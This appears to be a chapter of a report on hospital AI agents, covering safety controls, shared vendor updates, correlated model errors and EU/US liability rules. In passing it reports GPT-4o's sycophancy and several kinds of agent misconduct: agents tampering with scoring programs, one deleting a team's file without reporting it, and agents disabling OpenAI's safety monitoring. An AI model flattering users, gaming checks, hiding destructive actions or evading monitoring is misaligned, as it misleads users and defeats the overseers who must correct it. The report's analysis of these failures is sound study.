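The treater's three interlocks show why industrial testing can be so thorough. The valve may open only when temperature, pressure and circulation are all acceptable. Each is either acceptable or not, so testers can try all eight combinations, along with values just above and below each limit.

An AI agent's possible inputs are too varied to list, so testers have to use a sample. An agent that passes all 300 test cases could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. These results hold only if the tests resemble the agent's real work and the model stays the same. The parts of IEC 61511 that depend on checking a program against a complete specification therefore do not carry over to the agent's own judgment.

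Industrial change controls carry over to a simple program that checks the agent's actions. A hospital could specify which drugs an agent may order and the highest dose of each, write those limits in ordinary code outside the model, and test them as thoroughly as a plant tests an interlock. The code would block a tenfold overdose regardless of why the agent proposed it. It could not check whether a permitted dose was right for a particular patient, so staff would still need to review a sample of the agent's choices within the limits.

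Separation also transfers well to agents. For example, the runtime can enforce tool permissions outside the model. Staff can review, approve, test and record changes to an agent much as they would changes to a controller, but passing a test gives less assurance for an agent.

For many industrial processes, the safe state is a shutdown, although shutting down can have hazards of its own. A hospital agent that stops may leave an urgent antibiotic unordered, so before using the agent, the hospital has to decide who will take over its unfinished work and make sure those people will know that it has stopped.

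Bypass controls are the easiest practice to copy. A hospital could require that a named person approve each bypass, that it appear on screen while active, and that it expire automatically. The hospital could also count bypasses, because if staff keep asking to bypass the same limit, the limit may be wrong or something else may need repair, as the heater did at Bayer. The hospital should find out which before the bypass becomes routine.

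## Central updates, faster repair and shared failure

Bayer's control program ran at one plant, so only people there could notice that operators were bypassing its interlocks. A vendor that maintains one product for hundreds of sites can compare reports from all of them and send every site the same correction. But a mistake in an update may also reach every site.

### What a vendor can learn from many sites

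Suppose an ordering agent makes a particular serious mistake once in every 10,000 orders. A hospital whose agent places 500 orders a day would see the mistake about once every 20 days and take about 100 days to collect five cases. Staff might treat each one as an isolated slip. A vendor with 200 such customers would collect five cases in about half a day.

This advantage depends on hospitals noticing the mistakes and reporting them. It also disappears when a fault affects only one site. If a hospital's unusual barcodes cause errors in 1% of its orders, its staff will see five errors a day, but the vendor will see five in 100,000 orders and may never notice a pattern.

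Anthropic's repair of its coding agent, Claude Code, is a well-documented case of a vendor working from pooled reports. After weeks of complaints about worse answers, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, all in the software around the model and not in its weights. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. A single customer would have struggled to work out that there were three faults.

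On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. MCP Directory's *Why Claude felt dumber in early 2026* explains that long pauses had made the program look frozen. Everyone who used the default then got weaker answers on hard tasks, and Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the program clear it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model seemed forgetful, and customers used up their allowances faster than expected, LeadDev reports. The bug got past code review, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product because it appeared only in these sessions, according to Devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*.

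Finally, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer. Internal tests looked fine. After users complained, Anthropic ran further tests and found that the instruction had lowered quality by 3%.

| Fault in Claude Code | Began | Repaired | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning history | March 26 | April 10 | 15 days |
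| Limit on words | April 16 | April 20 | 4 days |

These repairs were not especially fast. The faults that produced extra reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital lasted at most 19 days. The vendor's advantage was that each repair reached all its customers. Pooled reports help only if the vendor acts on them. Fortune (2026) describes users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

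Some customized agents avoided these faults. The three problems did not affect Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software send requests directly to the model, so deployers that had built their own runtime on the API avoided all three. Deployers that had built agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a set of ready-made components, were exposed. Customers who had chosen their own level of reasoning effort should have avoided the change to the default.

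### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software watches computers for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, the company sent its Windows customers a file describing new patterns to look for. The file relied on 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it crashed. Because the software runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

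CrowdStrike later explained that a bug in its automatic checker had let the file pass. The mismatch had gone unnoticed for months because earlier files had not used the twenty-first piece of information. Customers could stay on an older version of the main program, but these small files still went to everyone at once. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all those running Windows.

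CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff at each site had to start them one by one in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego measured the effect of the CrowdStrike outage on US hospitals in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They regularly probed the parts of hospital networks that anyone can reach over the internet, including the connections hospitals use to exchange health records, and looked for services that stopped responding. At least 759 hospitals had disruptions, and more than a fifth of the outages involved services that patients or their clinicians use directly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Most services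 returned within six hours, but some were down for more than two days.

The number of affected hospitals could be higher, because the researchers could not see computers that were cut off from the public internet, such as those at a nurses' station. However, they also could not confirm from outside that CrowdStrike's file had caused each outage. The study counted services that stopped and did not measure harm to patients.

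Mass General Brigham, the health system that tested the Epic sepsis model, was among those affected by the CrowdStrike outage. During such an outage, clinicians have to record patient information on paper. In Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*, Mass General Brigham executives said that preparing for another outage includes updating the procedures for working without electronic records. A hospital's fallback for a vendor's agent needs to be independent of that vendor, because a second agent running on the same hosted model would stop when the first did.

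A vendor can usually reverse a change to a hosted AI model without work at the customer's site, because the model runs on the vendor's computers. An agent whose runtime is installed on hospital machines is closer to the CrowdStrike case, because the vendor may be unable to send a repair if an update stops the runtime from starting.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

CrowdStrike's customers noticed the failure at once, but a fault in an AI model can be harder to recognize because the model keeps producing fluent answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

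OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. During one stage of training, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and the user ratings probably favored agreeable answers.

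The company put the new model through four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No specific measure of sycophancy |
| Trials by expert staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
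| A trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The user trial had the same weakness as the new training signal. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained partly on those ratings will do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers had the best evidence, but they had not explicitly called the problem sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, and later wrote that the decision "was the wrong call".

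The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days. No single deployer could have restored the old model for all of ChatGPT's users.

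But the update had reached all those users within two days of its release, and OpenAI had not announced it in advance because the company expected the change to be subtle. An organization that relied on ChatGPT for sensitive conversations had no reason to test it again that week. OpenAI has since promised to announce even small updates, add tests for sycophancy, and let concerns about behavior block a release even when the numerical results look good.

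### Average failures and simultaneous failures

Sharing an agent can make faults rarer but more widespread, without changing the average number of sites affected. Suppose each of 200 hospitals runs a separate agent with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault each year. On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 hospitals have a fault each year. If all 200 instead share one agent with the same 1% chance, most years have no fault, but once in 100 years, on average, all 200 hospitals fail together. The average is still 0.01 × 200 = 2 hospitals a year.

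| | 200 separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average site failures a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that all sites fail at once | Practically zero | 1% |

With separate agents, ten or more hospitals would have a fault in the same year less than once in 20,000 years. The number of hospitals that fail at once matters because hospitals help one another. Two hospitals that lose their ordering agents may be able to send patients elsewhere or borrow staff, but if all 200 lose theirs, neighboring hospitals have the same problem.

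The number of failures leaves out how long each one lasts. Total exposure can be measured in site-days, where one site-day means one hospital working with the fault for one day:

Average exposure per year = number of sites × yearly chance of a fault × days until repair

If each hospital takes 30 days to find and repair a fault in its own agent, the separate agents produce an average of 200 × 0.01 × 30 = 60 site-days of exposure a year. If the vendor repairs the shared agent in four days, the average is 200 × 0.01 × 4 = 8. Central maintenance therefore reduces average exposure by 87%, although a shared fault, when one occurs, would cause 800 site-days of exposure in four days.

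In general, central maintenance gives less total exposure when the chance of a fault multiplied by the repair time is lower for the shared agent than for a separate one. If the vendor repaired faults in four days, the shared agent would be worse than the separate ones only if its yearly chance of a serious fault exceeded 7.5%. If the vendor took 34 days, as Anthropic did to reverse its change to reasoning effort, the shared agent would already be worse, with 68 site-days of exposure.

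The same exposure can cause different amounts of harm, because a day without a working agent may do more damage when nobody nearby can help. If repairs take 30 days for local systems and four for the shared one, the shared system does less harm on average unless each site-day is more than 7.5 times as damaging when every hospital fails together as when one fails alone. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI agents. It may be close to one for a fault that makes summaries slightly worse, but it could be very large for a fault that stops urgent drug orders across a region.

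Vendors can reduce the shared risk by releasing an update to a few sites first. Suppose a vendor updates ten of the 200 hospitals and catches 80% of serious faults there before updating the rest. The chance that all 200 fail falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the average number of hospital failures falls from 2 to 0.48. This works only if the vendor's checks can detect the fault. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed the first machines to receive it, but positive feedback from OpenAI's trial users did not reveal that the model was sycophantic.

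The pilot sites also need to resemble the other sites that will receive the update. A pilot at ten large teaching hospitals might not reveal a fault that appears only where one pharmacist covers the night shift, or show that the update breaks a local rule at another hospital.

### Separate agents that rely on similar models

Hospitals that build their own agents on the same vendor's model share part of their risk of failure. Local instructions and tools can change how each agent behaves, but all the agents still depend on that model. Reliability engineers divide each system's risk in such cases into an independent part and a common part. If 30% of each hospital's 1% annual risk comes from the common model, there is a 0.3% chance each year that all of them fail together. The average remains two failures a year.

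Researchers call reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, which Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled mathematically in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization even though its correlated errors can leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judges would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a shared model's errors as perfectly correlated across institutions. That is true of a fixed formula that scores the same person everywhere, but less true of language-model agents, because they receive different local text and can answer differently each time.

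Buying from different vendors may not make the errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

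Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to make more of the same mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Hospitals that each choose one of the best models may therefore have more weaknesses in common than hospitals that choose less carefully.

Some connections between vendors' models are hidden from customers. A model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A deployer that buys a second model as a backup can test whether the two fail together by running both on its own difficult cases and comparing their mistakes, since it can't tell from the vendors' names.

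The chance figures probably make the models look more alike than they are. They assume that every wrong answer is equally tempting, but a question may have one wrong answer that would mislead almost anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how one assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one includes. Kim and colleagues' results are strong evidence that different models share mistakes, but they do not give a fixed level of dependence that a hospital could use in the 200-site calculation.

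Shared errors also make one model less reliable at checking another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake. The effect was larger when the graded model came from the same company as the grader or had the same design. A hospital that has a second model review its agent's orders should therefore measure how many known errors the reviewer catches, especially if both models come from one vendor.

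Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every employer ranks the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model and it ranked people the same way each time, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people.

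This may not be worse for applicants overall. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg, who argue that about as many people get jobs in the end and that those with several offers have more choice. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) also doubt that monoculture raises the risk that some people are shut out everywhere, and they warn against a quick analogy with crops that share a disease. Their argument concerns fairness in decisions such as hiring and lending. The case against a shared medical agent is more direct. If the agent misses a patient's sepsis and the patient moves to another hospital that uses the same agent, the second hospital may miss it too, whereas a different system would have a better chance of catching the error.

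Using different models does not always mean accepting lower accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research by Black and colleagues, which found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A group of hospitals could check such models against one another, although each extra model would need its own testing and maintenance.

### How safe the vendor's own model is

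All these comparisons assume that the vendor's agent is reasonably safe, but vendors' models differ greatly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they were supposed to respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

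The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Small differences in the results mean little because the measurements are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The scenarios were designed to reveal cheating, so neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent would cheat in a hospital. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

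The ranking also changes with the hazard. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, although Google's models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating. A hospital whose agent reads email from strangers might give more weight to resistance to hidden instructions than a plant whose agent reads only its own maintenance records.

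Other testers may also undercount cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' work, and treats its results as minimum estimates because the model can miss cases. A vendor's control over its own systems doesn't guarantee safe behavior either. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

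A central update can raise or lower this baseline. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and customers who moved to Opus 5.5 got a model that cheated much less often on this test. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, according to results Gray Swan published within a week of each other. A site that switched from Neon to Hydrogen, perhaps to save money, could have an agent that cheats more than twice as often, even though the vendor and model generation stayed the same.

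## Who tests a customized system and who answers for it

When a hospital changes the model behind its agent, someone has to test the result, and someone has to answer for it if a patient is harmed. The people legally responsible may not be the ones who can see what the agent is doing.

### Who can see a fault and stop the agent

To find out why an agent canceled a drug order, an investigator needs the model's version, the text it received, its answer, and the tool requests that followed. The hospital's ordering system may record only the cancellation. Access to the rest depends mainly on where the model runs.

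| | Vendor-run agent | Fine-tuned model hosted by the vendor | Model on the hospital's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of what the model read and wrote | The vendor; the hospital sees what the product lets it export | The vendor for the model; the hospital for any runtime it built | The hospital, if it set up logging |
| Detecting misuse | The vendor across all customers; the hospital among its own staff | Both, though the vendor's checks may not cover local hazards | The hospital |
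| Detecting a loss of accuracy | The hospital on its own cases; the vendor if several sites report the fault | Mainly the hospital, since no other site runs that version | The hospital |
| Shutting down the model | The vendor; the hospital can stop using it | The vendor; the hospital can stop using it | The hospital |
| Stopping the agent's actions | The hospital, by withdrawing its access to tools | The hospital, in the same way | The hospital, in the same way |

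A vendor learns about rare faults by pooling reports from many customers, which it can't do for a fine-tuned model that it hosts for a single hospital. Hospital staff could easily miss this and assume that because the vendor runs the computers, it is also watching the quality of the answers.

The EU's AI Act sets minimum duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

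Six months of records may be too little to trace a slow or silent failure. The lead-test reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital sent no alerts for 850 days before anyone repaired it. With only six months of records, investigators could not have seen when the alerts stopped. A hospital that wants to trace such failures needs to keep change records and samples of the agent's work for years, within the limits of privacy law.

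### How many hospitals test their models

Even hospitals with full access to the data do not always test their predictive models. Nong and colleagues published national figures in *Health Affairs* in 2025, using a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of nonfederal hospitals. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. About 25% of all hospitals therefore used models without checking their accuracy on their own patients.

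According to MedTech Dive, 79% of the hospitals with predictive models had some from the developer of their EHR software, 59% had some from other companies, and slightly more than half had built some themselves. Nearly all of these hospitals used the models to predict the course of inpatients' illnesses, so errors could affect care.

Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A hospital that can afford data scientists can both build models and test them, so this doesn't show that building a model makes a hospital more careful. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients.

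These hospitals depend most on the vendor, which is least able to see a fault that exists only at their site. The survey covered predictive models and relied on hospitals' own accounts. It predates most hospital agents, which are harder to test because their answers are open-ended, so current rates for agents could be quite different.

### How a deployer becomes the provider under EU law

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the organization that develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists three ways in which a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system:

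1. The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. The deployer makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. The deployer changes the purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that it becomes high-risk.

A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its purpose, such as triage of emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU safety law. Medical devices that need such an assessment will remain subject to both the Act and EU safety law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry had asked for a single set of rules and did not get it.

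The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change that meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects compliance with those requirements, which cover matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management, or alters the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*.

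The same change can therefore be routine for one product and substantial for another. If a vendor's assessment covers retraining on local records within set limits, a hospital that stays within them remains a deployer. If the assessment does not mention retraining, a hospital that retrains the system may become the provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) argues that vendors can therefore decide strategically how much their assessment covers, because a narrow one leaves more of the later work to customers.

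Schnurr, who wrote the analysis for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also describes changes that the definition does not clearly cover or exclude. A deployer might adjust a threshold through the vendor's settings page, retrain the system on newer data of the same kind, or receive a vendor update that replaces the underlying model. Each of these can change the risk. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU regulators already do for medical software.

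A change in one system can also harm another that nobody has modified. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to set alert thresholds on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it, as its assessment allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system then receives scores outside the range its vendor tested, and its alerts get worse. The recalibration may not count as a substantial modification of either system, so the Act may not require anyone to reassess the combination, and only the hospital can see both systems.

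### What the original vendor still owes

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original vendor is no longer the provider of that system but must still help the new provider. Under the July 2026 amendments, this help can include technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A hospital needs this information because the company that trained the model can assess its weaknesses better than the hospital can from the outside.

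The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that does so anyway takes on the provider's duties but has no right under this rule to the vendor's documents. A separate paragraph, which has no such exception, requires suppliers of models and components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help they will give. Schnurr considers it unclear which rule prevails when a vendor has banned the change but its model ends up inside a high-risk system.

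The vendor may not hear about changes or faults either. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about a change. If a hospital discovers a dangerous fault in its modified version that the unmodified product shares, the vendor may never learn of it.

These duties do not apply yet. They take effect on December 2, 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and on August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

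Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. These systems generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Some deployers therefore have a reason to leave an old agent unchanged, even when it needs repair.

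### The compute threshold for modified models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which agents run. Their providers must document how they trained the model, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses training compute, the number of calculations that training requires:

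compute for the modification / compute for the original model > 1/3

A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. If fine-tuning updates all the weights, the ratio of fine-tuning compute to original training compute is therefore about the amount of new text divided by the amount of original text. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on 100,000 records of 5,000 tokens each, going through them three times, uses 1.5 billion tokens. If the vendor trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio is 0.01%. The hospital would need more than 3,000 times as much text to reach the threshold.

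The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The compute threshold spares small developers much paperwork, but it does not reliably indicate whether a model is still safe. Medical fine-tuning removed most of UltraMedical's refusals, and that kind of training normally uses a tiny fraction of the original compute. A hospital below the threshold still has to consider Article 25, because a small amount of fine-tuning could substantially modify a high-risk system.

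### Devices made in a hospital, and liability for injuries

Since 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has let hospitals make devices, including software, for their own patients without the full approval process that companies face. The hospital must meet the basic safety requirements, work under a quality management system, and review its experience with the device. It must also explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and publish a declaration about the device. It cannot pass the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale.

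On a literal reading of the AI Act, an agent that a hospital builds to propose doses could avoid the high-risk duties that a vendor's agent for the same task would face. A medical device is high-risk under the Act only if it needs an independent assessment, and a device made under the hospital exemption does not need one. The hospital would still have to meet the device rules, and it would lose the exemption as soon as it gave the agent to a separately owned hospital.

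The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured patients claim compensation, which neither of the laws above does. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer must pay for injuries that its defective product causes, even if nobody can show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove one.

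Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. The modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This would be hard to show after fine-tuning, which can change both the model's medical knowledge and its refusals at once.

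A vendor that hosts the fine-tuning may remain liable, because the directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorizes or consents to it. A vendor that sells fine-tuning as a service, screens the training data and tests the result has arguably consented. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it on its own machines has a weaker argument that the vendor consented.

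It is also uncertain whether a hospital that uses a modified agent only on its own patients has put it into service as the directive defines the term. The *Veedfald* case (2001) suggests that it might have. A fluid made in a Danish hospital pharmacy had ruined a donated kidney before the transplant, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the makers could be liable under the previous directive even though the fluid had never been on sale. Courts have not yet decided whether this reasoning applies to software that a hospital has modified.

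### The rules in the United States

The US has no general law like the AI Act, so much depends on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines.
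- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The last condition is hard for language models to meet. An agent can list the patient's weight, kidney function and the guideline it retrieved, but its explanation may not describe how it chose the dose. A doctor in an emergency may also have no time to check.

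If the software is a medical device, its manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission for significant changes, but can get permission for some of them in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA allows plans for changes that differ between sites, so a plan could permit retraining on each hospital's records as long as the new version passes a fixed test.

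Such a plan allows a device to be adapted to local conditions while the manufacturer remains responsible for it. The plan is the manufacturer's, so it does not cover a hospital that retrains the device in some other way. FDA deals mainly with companies that sell devices, and it is unsettled how far the agency would treat a hospital as a manufacturer for altering software used only on its own patients.

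Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about vendors' tools. Since January 2025, certified EHR software with a predictive tool has had to provide 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer tested it and will maintain it. A hospital can use them to judge whether a tool suits its patients and decide what to test first.

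On October 26, 2026, the federal health technology office (ONC) finalized a rule that ends this requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria. ONC had proposed removing 34 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Although ONC scaled back much of the proposal, the final rule still removes the requirement for AI "model cards". It takes effect on December 27, 2026, except for some provisions that start on January 1.

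ONC aims to reduce costs for developers and hospitals. Vendors can still provide the information voluntarily, and hospitals can ask for it in contracts. A large health system may have enough bargaining power to get it, but a small rural hospital probably has less and is also less likely to have staff who can test the tool.

### One hospital, three changes

Suppose a hospital licenses an agent that summarizes patients' notes. The vendor hosts it and sells it only for that purpose. The hospital first rewrites the agent's instructions so that summaries leave out resolved problems. It then fine-tunes the model on summaries written by its own doctors. Finally, it lets the agent read laboratory results and propose drug doses for a doctor to approve.

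| Change | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The vendor is probably still the provider and the hospital a deployer | Probably not a device; the hospital answers for its own negligence |
| Fine-tuning | The same under the AI Act; liability for defects may shift | The same, with a stronger duty in practice to test the new version |
| Proposing doses | The hospital probably becomes the provider of a new medical device | Depends on whether doctors can review the basis for each dose |

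**New instructions.** A summary that only condenses the patient's record is probably not a medical device, although one that selects what matters for treatment comes closer. If the agent isn't high-risk, the rule on substantial modification of high-risk systems does not apply. Liability could still be disputed if a hospital's new instruction led the agent to omit an old allergic reaction as "resolved" and a patient received the drug again. The vendor would argue that the instruction caused the injury, and the hospital would reply that a safe product should never omit an allergy. Whether the instruction counts as a substantial modification under the liability directive would depend partly on whether the vendor had foreseen such instructions when it assessed the risks. The hospital's strongest evidence would be a test of the same cases with and without the instruction.

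**Fine-tuning.** The hospital's fine-tuning is far below the compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, control over the weights may also help determine who modified a model, and here the vendor keeps the weights. So the hospital could fine-tune away much of the model's caution without taking on any new duty under the AI Act. If it ran the model on its own machines, it would have a weaker case that the vendor shared control, and no vendor would be testing the result.

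Software that provides information for treatment decisions generally needs an independent assessment under EU device law, so an agent that proposes doses would become high-risk under the AI Act. The hospital would become its provider because it changed the agent's purpose, even if it altered no code. The device rules would apply at once and the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028. If the vendor had prohibited such use, the hospital could not use the ordinary rule to demand the vendor's help with the assessment. It might instead try to rely on the exemption for devices made in hospitals, but it would have to show that no equivalent product met its patients' needs. Whether adapting a vendor's agent counts as making a device is also debatable.

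In the US, the hospital would have a good case that the agent is not a device if it shows the doctor the relevant results and the dosing rule, and the doctor has time to check them. The case is much weaker if the agent displays only a number or is used in emergencies. Under either country's rules, a doctor who approves a wrong dose may share responsibility.

The law is least clear when the third change happens without anyone deciding to make it, as when a doctor asks the summarizing agent what dose to give and the agent answers. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to agents that drift into high-risk work through their own actions, because it assumes that someone deliberately changed the purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 would extend the high-risk category to connected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.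 This would help classify such systems but would not settle who is responsible for them. A hospital can avoid some of this uncertainty by using a control outside the model to block dose proposals until it decides to allow them.

### What contracts shift to the deployer

Contracts often determine who ultimately pays. A vendor might void its warranty on any version the customer has changed, make the customer responsible for checking every output, or limit damages to a year's fees. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an agent, and a fault in the vendor's model leads to a $2 million settlement with a patient. Under such a limit, the hospital could recover at most $200,000 from the vendor, even if it had not changed the agent at all.

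In the EU, a contract between the hospital and the vendor can only divide the cost between them. It cannot take away a patient's rights under the liability directive. Contracts may also have limited effect on who counts as the provider. Article 25 expressly allows for them when a deployer puts its name on a system, but has no such provision for when the deployer substantially modifies the system or changes its purpose.

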